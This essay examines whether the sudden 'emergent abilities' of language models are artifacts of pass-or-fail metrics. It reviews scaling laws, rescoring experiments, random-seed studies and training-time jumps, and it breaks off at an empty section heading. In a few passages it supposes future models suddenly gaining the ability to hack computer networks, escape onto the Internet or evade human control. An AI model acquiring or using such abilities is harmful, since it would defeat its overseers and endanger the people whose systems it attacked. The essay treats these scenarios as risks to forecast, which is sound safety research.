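# Emergent abilities as metric artifacts, and what this means for sudden AI danger

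## Emergent abilities and the fear of sudden dangerous capability

An emergent ability of a language model is one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The phrase came into general use in 2022, when researchers collected dozens of cases in which scores on a task stayed near zero, or near chance, over a long range of model sizes and then rose steeply. People concerned with AI safety read these cases as a warning that if arithmetic can appear without notice, an ability to break into computers might too.

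Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the reported jumps in ability come mainly from how researchers score a model's outputs, while the underlying competence improves smoothly. Some readers took this metric-artifact explanation as reassurance about danger as well as about test scores. Whether it justifies reassurance about danger is a separate question, which depends in good part on factors other than scoring.

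### Tokens, loss and pass-or-fail scores

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numerical settings) to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in the training text. The loss is the average penalty for giving the correct token a low probability, usually calculated as the negative logarithm of that probability. A lower loss is better, and it would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1.

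Take the sum 100 + 278, which Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* uses to explain the dispute. The answer is 378. Suppose that each digit is one token, that three models of increasing size all get the 3 and the 7 right, and that each model writes whichever last digit it finds most probable. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Model | Probability of 8 (correct) | Probability of 6 (wrong) | Loss on the last digit | Answer | Exact match |
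|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.61 | 376 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 376 | 0 |
| Large | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 378 | 1 |

Exact match scores an answer 1 if all of it is correct and 0 otherwise. The loss falls at every step. A researcher who saw only the last column would report that the ability to do this sum appeared suddenly in the large model.

Loss also falls very regularly as models grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it follows a power law in model size, in the amount of training data and in the computing power used for training, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Such a fitted curve is called a scaling law. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the law for model size *N* is *L* ∝ *N*^(−0.076), and the exponent for data is about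 −0.095. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and multiplying it by ten lowers the loss by about 16%. The reason the curve has this shape "remains unclear", according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). A scaling law is therefore an observed regularity in the loss, and it does not predict the size at which a model will start to write 378.

### Predictable loss beside surprising abilities

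Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, examined that gap in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They found it paradoxical that developers could predict a model's loss before training it but not which specific things it would be able to do. Their main example was three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

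They explained that any single task is a tiny part of everything a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text changes smoothly. They compared this to weather, where one day's temperature is harder to forecast than the average for the season. They also argued that predictable loss makes a large training run a safer investment, so companies keep building bigger models, which also turn out to have unexpected abilities.

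A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the definition that most researchers still use. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, they called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They added that extrapolation from small models would not have predicted such an ability, and that on a graph, performance stays near random up to some critical scale and then rises well above random. They adapted the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 scored close to zero until about 2 × 10^22 floating-point operations of training computation (13 billion parameters), and Google's LaMDA until about 10^23 (68 billion).

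Their most telling case is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on it. Its developers, who had the results for every smaller model, suspected the architecture was at fault and suggested a different design. Google then trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters and no such redesign, and it scored above chance, which showed that the redesign wasn't necessary.

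In the same paper, Wei and colleagues reported that the scale at which an ability emerged could differ between models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice its size did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. They also warned that scoring long answers by exact match could make steady improvement look like emergence. On six tasks, they found that the loss was already improving at model sizes where the ordinary scores were flat, but they could not use the loss to predict the size at which the scores would rise sharply.

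The definition spread quickly. *Emergence* (2025) reports more than 5,500 citations of the paper, and Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, call its definition the most used in the academic literature. They prefer a stricter standard, which counts an ability as emergent when researchers can find a new, compact mechanism inside the network that explains it. An abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet that standard, but the argument about danger developed around such curves.

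### Why safety writers took the reports as a warning

Concern about emergence is older than the 2022 definition. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), Steinhardt argued that emergence means machine-learning systems can quickly change character. *Let's Talk About Emergence* recounts that Hendrycks and colleagues, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, gave the unpredictability of emergence as a leading reason for more safety work. Ganguli and colleagues warned, based on their addition curve, that although the abilities they had shown were innocuous, harmful ones might also appear at scale and be hard to anticipate. By 2023 the worry had reached the public. An open letter with more than 1,000 signatories asked for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments and complained of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

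Suppose a company tests each new model for the ability to break into computer networks, and every model so far has scored zero. If the skill improves steadily with size, a row of zeros from ever larger models is reassuring. But if the skill is emergent, the zeros are weak evidence about the next model, which may have the skill when its training ends. This is true even though the company may be able to forecast that model's loss very accurately. In a passage written before the mirage paper, the essayist Gwern imagined asking a forecaster at what loss a language model could "hack computers and escape onto the Internet", but the forecaster can only extrapolate the loss itself.

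### Sharpness and unpredictability

Schaeffer and colleagues split emergence into two properties: sharpness, where an ability goes from absent to present almost at once, and unpredictability, where nobody can tell beforehand at what scale this will happen. The published cases seemed to have both, so it is easy to mistake evidence against one for evidence against the other.

Barnett (2023) posted *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and a commenter there compared two claims that illustrate the difference between sudden and unpredictable gains in capability. The first is that language models will suddenly become competent at hacking once their training computation reaches 10^28 operations. The second is that they will suddenly become competent at some amount of training computation that nobody can predict.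 The commenter found both worrying, because in either case models go from being unable to hack into computers to being able to, but thought the second was much worse. That seems right. If the threshold is known, a company can strengthen its defences before it starts a run of that size, and a government can write the figure into a rule. If it is unknown, any run larger than all previous ones could produce the capability before anyone has prepared for it.

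An ability can also improve gradually and still be hard to predict. Replying to the mirage paper and similar criticism, Wei granted in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that accuracy might well look continuous if someone trained a model at every intermediate size, but argued that the flat stretch before the rise would still give no clue to where the rise begins. He contrasted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations, which its developers could predict from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, with behaviours that nobody could predict even from models trained with half the computation.

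A sharp change may be partly foreseeable. In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, Steinhardt proposed a rule of thumb that an ability is a good candidate to emerge later if it would help a model lower its training loss and present models lack it. The rule helps identify which abilities may emerge, but it does not predict when they will.

Sharpness also needs a measure, because "almost at once" means different things to engineers and legislators. The transition width is the change in capability, or the time, needed to raise the chance of success from 10% to 90%. GPT-3's addition scores give a rough illustration, with model size standing in for capability. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model scored 80%. An S-shaped logistic curve through these two points, plotted against the logarithm of size, rises from 10% to 90% over about a twentyfold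 increase in parameters. This estimate is crude, since the same curve gives almost 3% for a 6-billion-parameter model, while the models below that size scored under 1%.

The transition spans a twentyfold increase in model size, which by Kaplan and colleagues' exponent lowers loss by only about a fifth. Developers also increase model size in large steps. The PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, roughly eightfold each time, and at that rate a twentyfold transition takes about one and a half steps. How long the transition lasts depends on how fast models grow. If the largest models doubled in size every six months, it would last a little over two years; if they doubled every two months, it would last less than nine months. A transition that looks gradual on a graph of model size can therefore be abrupt for an institution that needs a year to act.

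### The argument in four premises and a conclusion

Reassuring interpretations of the mirage paper appeared within days. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from the authors' own university, concluded that nobody need worry about accidentally creating artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broadly human-level abilities. It quoted Schaeffer as saying that if such a system emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". A letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, expressed the same confidence about AI systems that learn to deceive people. Barnett drew the more practical conclusion that if abilities are predictable, forecasters can work out in advance when dangerous ones will arrive.

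Written out in full, the argument for reassurance runs as follows, with the last line as its conclusion:

1. The reported jumps in ability come from the metrics.
2. Competence itself improves smoothly.
3. People can foresee competence that improves smoothly.
4. Smooth, foreseeable competence produces harm that grows gradually.
5. So there is no sharp threshold of danger.

Schaeffer and colleagues defend premise 1 with a mathematical model and a set of tests. They say their claim is only that earlier reports of emergent abilities may be a mirage, not that language models cannot have such abilities. Premise 2 goes further, since it covers abilities that nobody has yet rescored or even tested. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, objected in the Quanta article that some jumps remain under continuous metrics.

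Premise 3 is an inference from the shape of a curve to what forecasters can do with it. An objection in the LessWrong discussion is that once the results are in, somebody can always find a scale on which they form a straight line, but a forecaster has to choose the scale beforehand. Wei agrees that a surrogate metric that changes early and gradually would be very valuable if it predicted success on a pass-or-fail task, but when he wrote, he had seen no substantial evidence that any did.

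Unlike these, premise 4 concerns the world rather than measurement. Some harms are graded outcomes, whose size varies continuously with the competence behind them. A swindler whose messages become slightly more convincing takes slightly more money. Other harms look like all-or-nothing outcomes, with no partial version that matters. One LessWrong commenter contrasted an AI system that can design 90% of a pathogen, which people might survive, with one that can design all of it. Wei defends exact match for arithmetic on similar grounds, because someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for 37. If a harm is all-or-nothing, a pass-or-fail score describes the danger better than a smooth score does, even where the smooth score describes the model better.

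That ground alone is not enough to reject premise 4. The probability of an all-or-nothing event can rise gradually over years, and a wide enough transition would leave room for failed attempts, warnings and countermeasures. There would be no such room if the transition were narrow or if a single success caused irreversible harm. The premise may therefore hold for fraud and fail for escape from human control, or hold for both, depending on how many attempts an AI system can make, who is defending against it and how fast its abilities are improving.

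## How a choice of metric turns smooth improvement into a jump

Premise 1 of the argument for reassurance is that the reported jumps in ability come from the metrics. To support it, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that loss falls smoothly as models grow, and use a short formula to calculate the score a model of each size should get. They then test their explanation on language models, published benchmark results and image networks.

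### From a smooth loss to a steep score

Suppose that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters *N*:

loss = (*N*/*c*)^*α*

The constant *c* is the model size at which the loss equals 1. The exponent *α* is negative, so larger models have a lower loss. Schaeffer and colleagues chose a power law for illustration, and their argument does not depend on that exact form.

Because the loss on a token is a negative logarithm, reversing the logarithm recovers *p*, the probability that the model gives to the correct token:

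*p* = exp(−loss)

Here exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Now suppose that the correct answer is *L* tokens long (*L* stands for length here, not loss) and that the researcher scores by exact match. If the chance of getting each token right is independent of the others, the chance of getting them all right is the product:

accuracy ≈ *p*^*L* = exp(−*L* × loss)

A researcher who wants to give partial credit can use token edit distance instead. This is the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one, so 376 is at distance 1 from 378. The average distance is roughly the average number of wrong tokens:

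token edit distance ≈ *L*(1 − *p*)

For an answer of five tokens, the formulas give these values:

| Loss per token | Chance of each correct token | Exact-match accuracy | Token edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

Halving the loss from 1.0 to 0.5 removes more than a third of the wrong tokens but adds only about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Halving it again adds 20 points. A researcher who looks only at accuracy will see little progress and then a lot, although the model made a good part of its progress while accuracy was rising slowly.

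The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and they say in an appendix that one of their steps is a far from rigorous approximation. The assumption matters less than it seems to. If a model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, the chance that it writes the whole correct answer is exactly the product of the probabilities of the correct tokens, as long as each is measured given the correct tokens before it.

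Averaging over questions of unequal difficulty causes a larger error. If a model's loss per token is 0.1 on half of a set of five-token questions and 1.9 on the other half, its average loss is 1.0. The formula gives an accuracy of 0.7% for that loss, but the model would get about 30% of the questions right. The formula is better for explaining the general shape of a curve than for predicting a particular score.

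### Multiple-choice questions

Multiplying probabilities cannot explain jumps on questions answered with a single choice. Wei and colleagues made this point in 2022, calling the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation" because jumps also occurred on many classification tasks.

Schaeffer and colleagues answer that the usual score for multiple-choice questions is discontinuous. This score, called multiple-choice grade, is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. If a model's probability for the correct one of two options rises from 45% to 55%, the grade jumps from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which meteorologists use to judge forecasts, changes much less. For a question with two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct answer, so here it falls from 0.30 to 0.20.

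This explains a jump in the score on one question. A benchmark score is an average over many questions. If the questions differ in difficulty, models will start to answer them correctly at different sizes, and the average will climb gradually. The average jumps only when models start to answer many questions correctly at about the same size, and the scoring rule does not explain why that should happen.

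### What longer answers do to the curve

Schaeffer and colleagues write that the formula produces a sharp and unpredictable ability on longer answers. Some algebra that is not in their paper shows that length has a more limited effect. The accuracy formula, written out in full, is:

accuracy = exp(−*L* × (*N*/*c*)^*α*)

The factor *L* can go inside the bracket by replacing *c* with a larger constant, *c* × *L*^(1/|*α*|). Accuracy on a long answer therefore follows the same curve as accuracy on a single token, with every model size multiplied by *L*^(1/|*α*|). Nearly all the published graphs use a logarithmic size axis, on which this multiplication moves the curve to the right without changing its shape.

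The length of the answer affects neither the maximum slope of the accuracy curve nor the width of the transition. Let *u* stand for *L* × loss, so that accuracy is exp(−*u*). The rate at which accuracy rises for each e-fold increase in *N* (a multiplication by 2.718) is |*α*| × *u* × exp(−*u*). This rate is greatest when *u* = 1, where it equals |*α*|/*e* and accuracy is 37%. To raise accuracy from 10% to 90%, the loss must fall by a factor of about 22, whether the answer has one token or fifty.

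So the steepness of the jump depends on *α*, which describes how fast the loss falls on the task. For GPT-3 on three-digit addition, a curve of this form through the scores of the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models has an *α* of about −0.93. It gives 0.6% at 6 billion parameters, which fits the smaller models' scores better than the logistic curve does.

But Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for text in general is only −0.076. With that exponent, accuracy would never rise by more than about 6 percentage points for a tenfold increase in model size, which nobody would have reported as a jump. To reproduce the jump, the loss on the digits of a sum has to fall with an exponent about twelve times as large as the one for ordinary text. The choice of metric does not explain that difference, which fits better with Ganguli and colleagues' observation that performance on one task can change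 quickly while the average over all text changes slowly.

Longer answers explain the flat stretch before the rise. If *α* is −1, a model must be 5 times as large to get the same score on a five-token answer as on a single-token answer, and 50 times as large for a fifty-token answer. Every model tested may then be too small to score much above zero.

Small test sets make this part look even flatter. A model with a loss of 1.0 gets 0.7% of five-token answers right, so on a test of 100 questions it has about a 50% chance of scoring zero. On 10,000 questions it would get about 67 right, and the researcher would know that the model had some ability.

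When accuracy is plotted against loss, the curve gets steeper as answers get longer. Accuracy rises from 10% to 90% over a range of loss equal to 2.2/*L*, which is 0.44 for five tokens and 0.022 for a hundred, so a tiny improvement in loss turns failure into success on a long task. However, if developers multiply the size of their models by a constant factor each year and *α* is the same for both tasks, a hundred-token task becomes feasible later than a five-token task, but its accuracy takes just as long to rise from 10% to 90%.

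### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to outside users at the time, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked each model to multiply two-digit numbers and to add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt.

On problems whose correct answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy showed the familiar jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same outputs by token edit distance, they found steady improvement instead. Only the scoring had changed, so it must explain the difference.

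They also generated more test questions to check whether the small models' accuracy was really zero. All four models did better than chance, even under exact match. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

The results on the larger test set are the stronger evidence against the claim of emergence, because an emergent ability is by definition one that smaller models lack, and here the smaller models had a little of it. The evidence for smoothness is weaker because the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and no choice of metric can make up for the lack of models between those sizes.

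### Counting jumps on BIG-Bench

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query the other model families with reported jumps, so they next analyzed published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. They reasoned that emergence should appear under every reasonable metric if it is a property of the models, but mostly under a few metrics if it comes from the scoring.

To find possible cases, they used an emergence score that BIG-Bench's creators devised. It divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next (strictly, the square root of the median squared change). The score is negative if the worst result came from a larger model than the best one. For example, five models of increasing size that score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 have an emergence score of 4, while five that score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50 have one of 49.

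Schaeffer and colleagues found possible emergence under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. They then checked a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand and found that the cases fell under 4 metrics. Two of these, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

That percentage is less decisive than it looks, because a metric used on many tasks will show up in many cases of any pattern. It would be more informative if compared with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use the same two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues' check on LaMDA avoids this problem. When they took tasks on which the LaMDA models jumped under multiple-choice grade and looked at the same models' Brier scores instead, the jumps disappeared.

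"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" adds that some reported jumps may be luck, because there are so many combinations of task, metric and model family in which one could occur. The paper puts the number at around a million, but its own figures of at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families multiply to about 88,000, which is still a large number.

### Producing jumps in vision networks

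In the remaining test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce abrupt new abilities, rather than remove them, by changing only the metric. They used networks that process images because they knew of no reports of such abilities there.

Schaeffer and colleagues trained small autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it, on a standard set of photographs. The average error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a new score, the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, and for certain cutoffs this score stayed low and then shot up. They got similar jumps from networks that classify handwritten characters and digits by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

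In a 2024 interview about the work of Schaeffer and colleagues, Miranda called this an interventional experiment because it changed one variable and caused the effect. The experiment proves that a metric can create a jump without any jump in the network. It does not establish whether metrics created the jumps reported in language models. The relevant evidence for that is the arithmetic and LaMDA results.

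### How far the claim goes

Schaeffer and colleagues made their wording more cautious between versions. In the May 2023 preprint, they wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the final paper, which won an award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, they wrote that it was "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". They also allowed that other abilities might really appear abruptly, because the power law itself changes at some size.

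The final version lists further limits. Several models with reported jumps, including PaLM, were private, so nobody outside the companies could rescore their answers. The best metric may depend on what people want from a model, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no research on whether people's judgments of quality also have a threshold.

Public accounts made bolder claims. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI in May 2023 that the mirage existed only because of the programmers' choice of metric. According to an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that the paper had left the 2022 work on emergence "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". The paper's evidence, which consists of two arithmetic tasks, one rescored model family and a demonstration on images, is too narrow to support that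 conclusion.

### Which metrics are natural

Wei does not dispute that improvement on some tasks looks smooth under another metric. He defends exact match as the score people want for sums, and argues that any scheme for giving partial credit to a wrong sum would be arbitrary. He adds that the choice of metric matters because researchers work to improve whatever earns credit on a benchmark.

Token edit distance shows what he means by arbitrary. Koyejo's group told Quanta Magazine that they wanted to know how well a model predicts each digit in turn, and the article remarks that 376 seems a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. But if each digit is a token, 376 and 978 are both one token away from the correct answer, 378, even though 376 is off by 2 and 978 is off by 600. A measure based on numerical distance would rank 376 above 978 and might produce a different curve.

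Wei also responds to critics who attribute the jumps to the logarithmic axis for model size. When he redrew GPT-3's arithmetic scores on a linear axis, the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. The formula supports this, because it gives a flat stretch near zero on either axis. Wei considers the logarithmic axis fair anyway, since developers increase model size by multiplication.

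In the sharpest complaint about the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, a LessWrong commenter argued that emergence is interesting because it appears on natural metrics, which people chose before they knew how the results would scale. The commenter objected that the smooth metrics were chosen afterwards, with a different one to explain away each jump. Georgetown's explainer also notes that researchers developed the alternatives only after seeing the jumps, and that a model that can almost do a task is often little more useful than one that can't do it at all.

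A defender of the paper replied that someone who had never heard of emergence might still want to give credit for nearly correct answers. The commenter thought researchers had neglected partial credit because people don't normally grade students that way, a habit that has more to do with cost than with any principle of measurement. Miranda also argues for partial credit, but on the grounds that many school exams do give it, so a pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks.

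The complaint is fairer about token edit distance than about the Brier score. Schaeffer and colleagues adapted token edit distance for their own purpose from a standard measure that counts characters. The Brier score dates from 1950, and BIG-Bench already used it, so nobody invented it to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. It also takes into account how confident the model was, which multiple-choice grade ignores.

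Neither metric suits every purpose. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is about what a score means for mastery of a task as well as the score's mathematical form. Counting correct sums is appropriate for someone who needs correct sums, but finding out whether a model that gets none right is close to succeeding requires a measure that changes before the first correct answer. It doesn't matter if that measure was invented after the fact, as long as it works on models that nobody has tested yet.

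The paper's defender predicted that edit distance and the Brier score would keep showing gradual progress on most benchmarks. Researchers have reported exceptions. For example, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of pass-or-fail scores but still finds abrupt changes in several continuous measures. A later commenter in the same discussion set a harder test by asking what the new metrics had successfully predicted in the two and a half years since they were introduced.

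## Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

If competence improves smoothly, as premise 2 of the argument for reassurance claims, a jump in a pass-or-fail score should disappear when researchers switch to a continuous metric. This happened on LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks. But according to Berti and colleagues, Wei and colleagues' 2022 results include four tasks, among them French-to-English translation, on which partial-credit scores jumped too. Later experiments tested the premise more directly by measuring loss or probability as well as accuracy.

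### A turning point in pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss (the loss on general training text) instead of by their size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and 28 smaller models on fewer tokens. They used the same mixture of English and Chinese text for all the models and tested them on 12 sets of tasks.

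Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the task sets, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions; C-Eval, a similar collection in Chinese; GSM8K, a set of math word problems; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

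Du and colleagues tested whether pass-or-fail scoring had caused the flat stretch by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the Brier score and the probability the model assigned to the correct option. Scores on both metrics became better than chance only when the loss fell below roughly the same threshold.

The Brier score had been improving before that point, but Du and colleagues do not count the early improvement. They add up the squared errors for all four options, so a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model that always puts all its confidence in option A scores 1.5, which is worse. Both models are guessing, so going from 1.5 to 0.75 only means that the guesses have become less overconfident.

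They make the same objection to the LaMDA result, Schaeffer and colleagues' best evidence on multiple-choice questions. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on those tasks, and the smaller models' scores improved smoothly without the models getting better at them. They acknowledge that this calculation depends on an assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the Brier score.

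Du and colleagues found that performance climbed gradually once loss fell below 2.2, so the curve bends rather than jumps. This supports the claim that abilities are unpredictable more than the claim that they are sharp. A forecaster who had only models with a loss above 2.2 would see a flat line and have no reason to expect it to turn upwards. Once researchers know the threshold, they can use a scaling law to calculate the model size and amount of data needed to reach it. But the 2.2 threshold holds only for this training text and tokenizer. Du and colleagues also used continuous metrics only for the two sets of exam questions. They scored the math problems by exact match, so the flat stretch there could still be a metric artifact.

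### The same recipe with different outcomes

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one model at each size. But training involves chance, because the network's initial parameters and the order of the training examples are random. A number called the random seed determines both. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* cites a 2021 finding that changing a single initial parameter by about one part in ten billion can alter the outcome as much as replacing all of them.

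In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small networks that differed only in their seed. In one experiment, with 200 seeds at each size, they trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed, with few in between.

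A graph that follows one random seed across network sizes can show a sudden jump, while a graph for another seed shows steady improvement. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of networks that scored above 20% rose gradually at most sizes, and so did the average score of those networks.

The two groups might have been an artifact of exact-match scoring, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous equivalent. They took the highest loss on any token of each sum's answer, because one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, and averaged these losses across the sums. The networks still formed two groups on this measure.

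One change was abrupt across the whole population, with successful networks appearing suddenly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer. (An attention head is a component that controls how much each earlier token contributes to the network's next calculation.) In a similar experiment on counting, no single-layer network could handle longer sequences, however wide it was, although all were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a skill needs a minimum capacity, which can be well below the size at which most networks learn it. A dangerous ability could therefore become possible in smaller models than the usual graphs suggest.

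They also tested Qwen2.5, a family of real language models. Training one from scratch hundreds of times would have cost too much, so they took the half-billion-parameter version, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, and continued training it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. At 5%, most of the resulting models scored near zero. At 10%, they split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them did about as well as guessing or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently reached that level with only 10%.

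The split also appeared in the models' loss on the questions, and a statistical test at the 10% mixture nearly ruled out a single group. The ordinary training loss, however, formed one smooth group. The skill that separated the models was also modest. Some models scored near zero, which is worse than guessing, because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how models learn a format than about how they acquire knowledge.

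A third experiment concerned grammar. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, an English speaker moves the main auxiliary verb and gets "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A network that moves the first auxiliary instead would write "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Zhao and colleagues trained networks on questions that fitted both rules, then tested them on sentences where the rules gave different answers. Greater capacity made the outcomes more extreme. Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70%, while most networks with six layers scored 100% and some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule perfectly. Test sentences like those in training would not have distinguished the two kinds of network, since both rules give the right answer on them.

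### A developer with one training run

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the chance of learning a skill can change smoothly with a network's size, even though each network either learns the skill or does not. If a company trains one very large model, and models of that size have a 30% chance of learning to break into computer networks, its model will probably lack the skill but may have it.

A model that lacks the skill is also weak evidence that the next one will lack it. The table gives the highest chance of success that would still produce a row of failures 5% of the time, if the runs are independent:

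| Training runs at the same size, all without the skill | Highest chance of learning it that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 200 | 1.5% |

The chance of learning the skill does not always rise with model size, so results from other sizes may not help. On the counting task, the share of successful networks fell over a range of widths before it rose again. The chance that at least one model learns the skill also rises with the number of developers. If five companies each train a model with a 10% chance of learning it, that chance is 41%.

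Luck matters most near the size at which a skill first becomes possible. In the counting experiment, the group of failing networks disappeared at the largest sizes, but in the addition experiment a group of the largest networks still failed, though most succeeded. A developer can therefore be more confident about skills that much smaller models already have than about skills that no model has yet shown, though a larger model could still lack a skill that smaller ones have.

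### Leaps during training

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracks how abilities arrive during training, which comparing finished models cannot show. The study used the Pythia models, whose developers released copies saved at regular intervals during training. It covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. The tasks were simple, such as repeating a sequence or continuing a numbered list.

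The probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then jumped between consecutive checkpoints. Checkpoints were usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the jump usually took less than 1% of training. Its timing depended on the random seed. Larger models learned the tasks earlier on average, and some smaller ones never learned them. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to repeat a sequence.

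The leap coincided with a change in a few attention heads. Before the leap, two of these heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text in the repetition task. Afterwards, one concentrated on the previous token and the other on the token that the model had to copy. To test whether this change caused the leap, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the version of the model saved just after the leap and imposed them on the version saved just before it. This recovered most of the ability, so the earlier version must already have had the other machinery it needed.

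Plotting probability can make a jump look sharper than it is. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is invisible on an ordinary graph, although it halves the loss from 13.8 to 6.9. Baherwani and colleagues avoid this problem in part of their work by measuring loss directly. They trained a small network to read 16 random binary digits and write 16 new ones, each of which depended on three of the originals. The loss on each new digit stayed flat for a long time and then dropped abruptly. In the case they examined closely, the drop came as two attention heads began attending to the right three positions. When the researchers pushed the attention towards those positions from the start, the network learned smoothly and almost at once.

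Input length also mattered. In another artificial task, the network had to find a few neighbouring cells in a row of cells. With short rows, it learned smoothly. As the rows got longer, the flat stretch grew and the drop became more abrupt. With 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps, although the rule was just as simple.

These results fit Ganguli and colleagues' explanation of how sudden changes on single tasks can coexist with a smooth scaling law. Baherwani and colleagues support the hypothesis that a language model learns many separate skills, each abruptly and at a different time. The total loss on 16 digits falls in visible steps, but with many thousands of skills the steps would be too small to see. If so, a smooth loss curve would not be evidence that any particular skill improves smoothly, and premise 2 would lose much of its support.

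The same averaging would hide jumps on a benchmark. Baherwani and colleagues tested one example at a time and found that the jumps came at different points in training for different examples of the same task.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* is weaker support for abrupt learning. It describes a 3.6-million-parameter network trained with five seeds to write Shakespeare one character at a time. The average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters in an S-shaped curve, and its pattern of word use changed at around the same time, while the loss fell smoothly. But a word counted as correct only if all of it appeared in the training text, and the network normally wrote the most probable character. Both rules are all-or-nothing, so smoothly changing probabilities could have produced the same result.

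### Grokking and hidden progress

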